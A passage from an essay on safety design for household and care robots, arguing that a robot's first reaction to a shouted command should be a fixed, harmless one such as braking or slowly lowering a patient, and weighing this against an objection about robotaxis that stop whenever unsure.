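which is true above about 0.06%. At the lower speed the robot can also stop within a few centimetres of a clear command. The five seconds are a guess, and a household with noisy children might want fewer.

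A person doesn't have to memorise the table, because every signal either slows or stops the robot. Once it has stopped, only the operator can restart it, except through the button's reset and start sequence. If someone panics and gives the wrong signal, or the robot interprets "wait" as "stop", it still reacts roughly as the person expected.

### The objection from context

Tandon and colleagues criticise robotaxis that stop whenever they are unsure, because a fixed response ignores context. A human driver would look at the scene first and perhaps pull onto the pavement. On this view, designers should focus on robots that understand what people mean, so that they can stop or move depending on which would help.

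Only the first reaction has to be fixed in advance, because the pan robot can brake and then work out what the person wanted. A better language model would improve that interpretation without changing the initial braking.

Robots would still need the fixed step even if they understood commands better. Suppose a robot interprets shouts correctly 99% of the time, sometimes by halting, sometimes by backing away and sometimes by speeding up to clear the area. It would usually do the right thing, but a person about to snatch a child out of its path has to act before seeing how it interpreted the shout, and couldn't predict which way it would move.

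The reply works only if the first reaction is harmless for as long as the interpretation takes. A robot can safely hold a pan still for ten seconds, but freezing halfway through lifting a patient may be unsafe, so the fixed reaction there should be to lower the patient slowly. A humanoid's fixed reaction might be to plant both feet and then sit down. The Machinery Regulation similarly doesn't require a machine to have an emergency stop if one wouldn't reduce the risk.

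This means fixing the reaction for each task, which makes the robot a little less predictable. If one robot both cooks and lifts patients, a visitor who shouts "stop" has to know that it will freeze in the kitchen but keep moving beside the bed. The visitor can usually see which job the robot is doing, and the robot can quickly say "lowering." A fixed reaction is harder to choose for a robotaxi because, even during the same job, stopping can be safe on one street and block an ambulance on the next. The car has to interpret at least part of the scene before it reacts.
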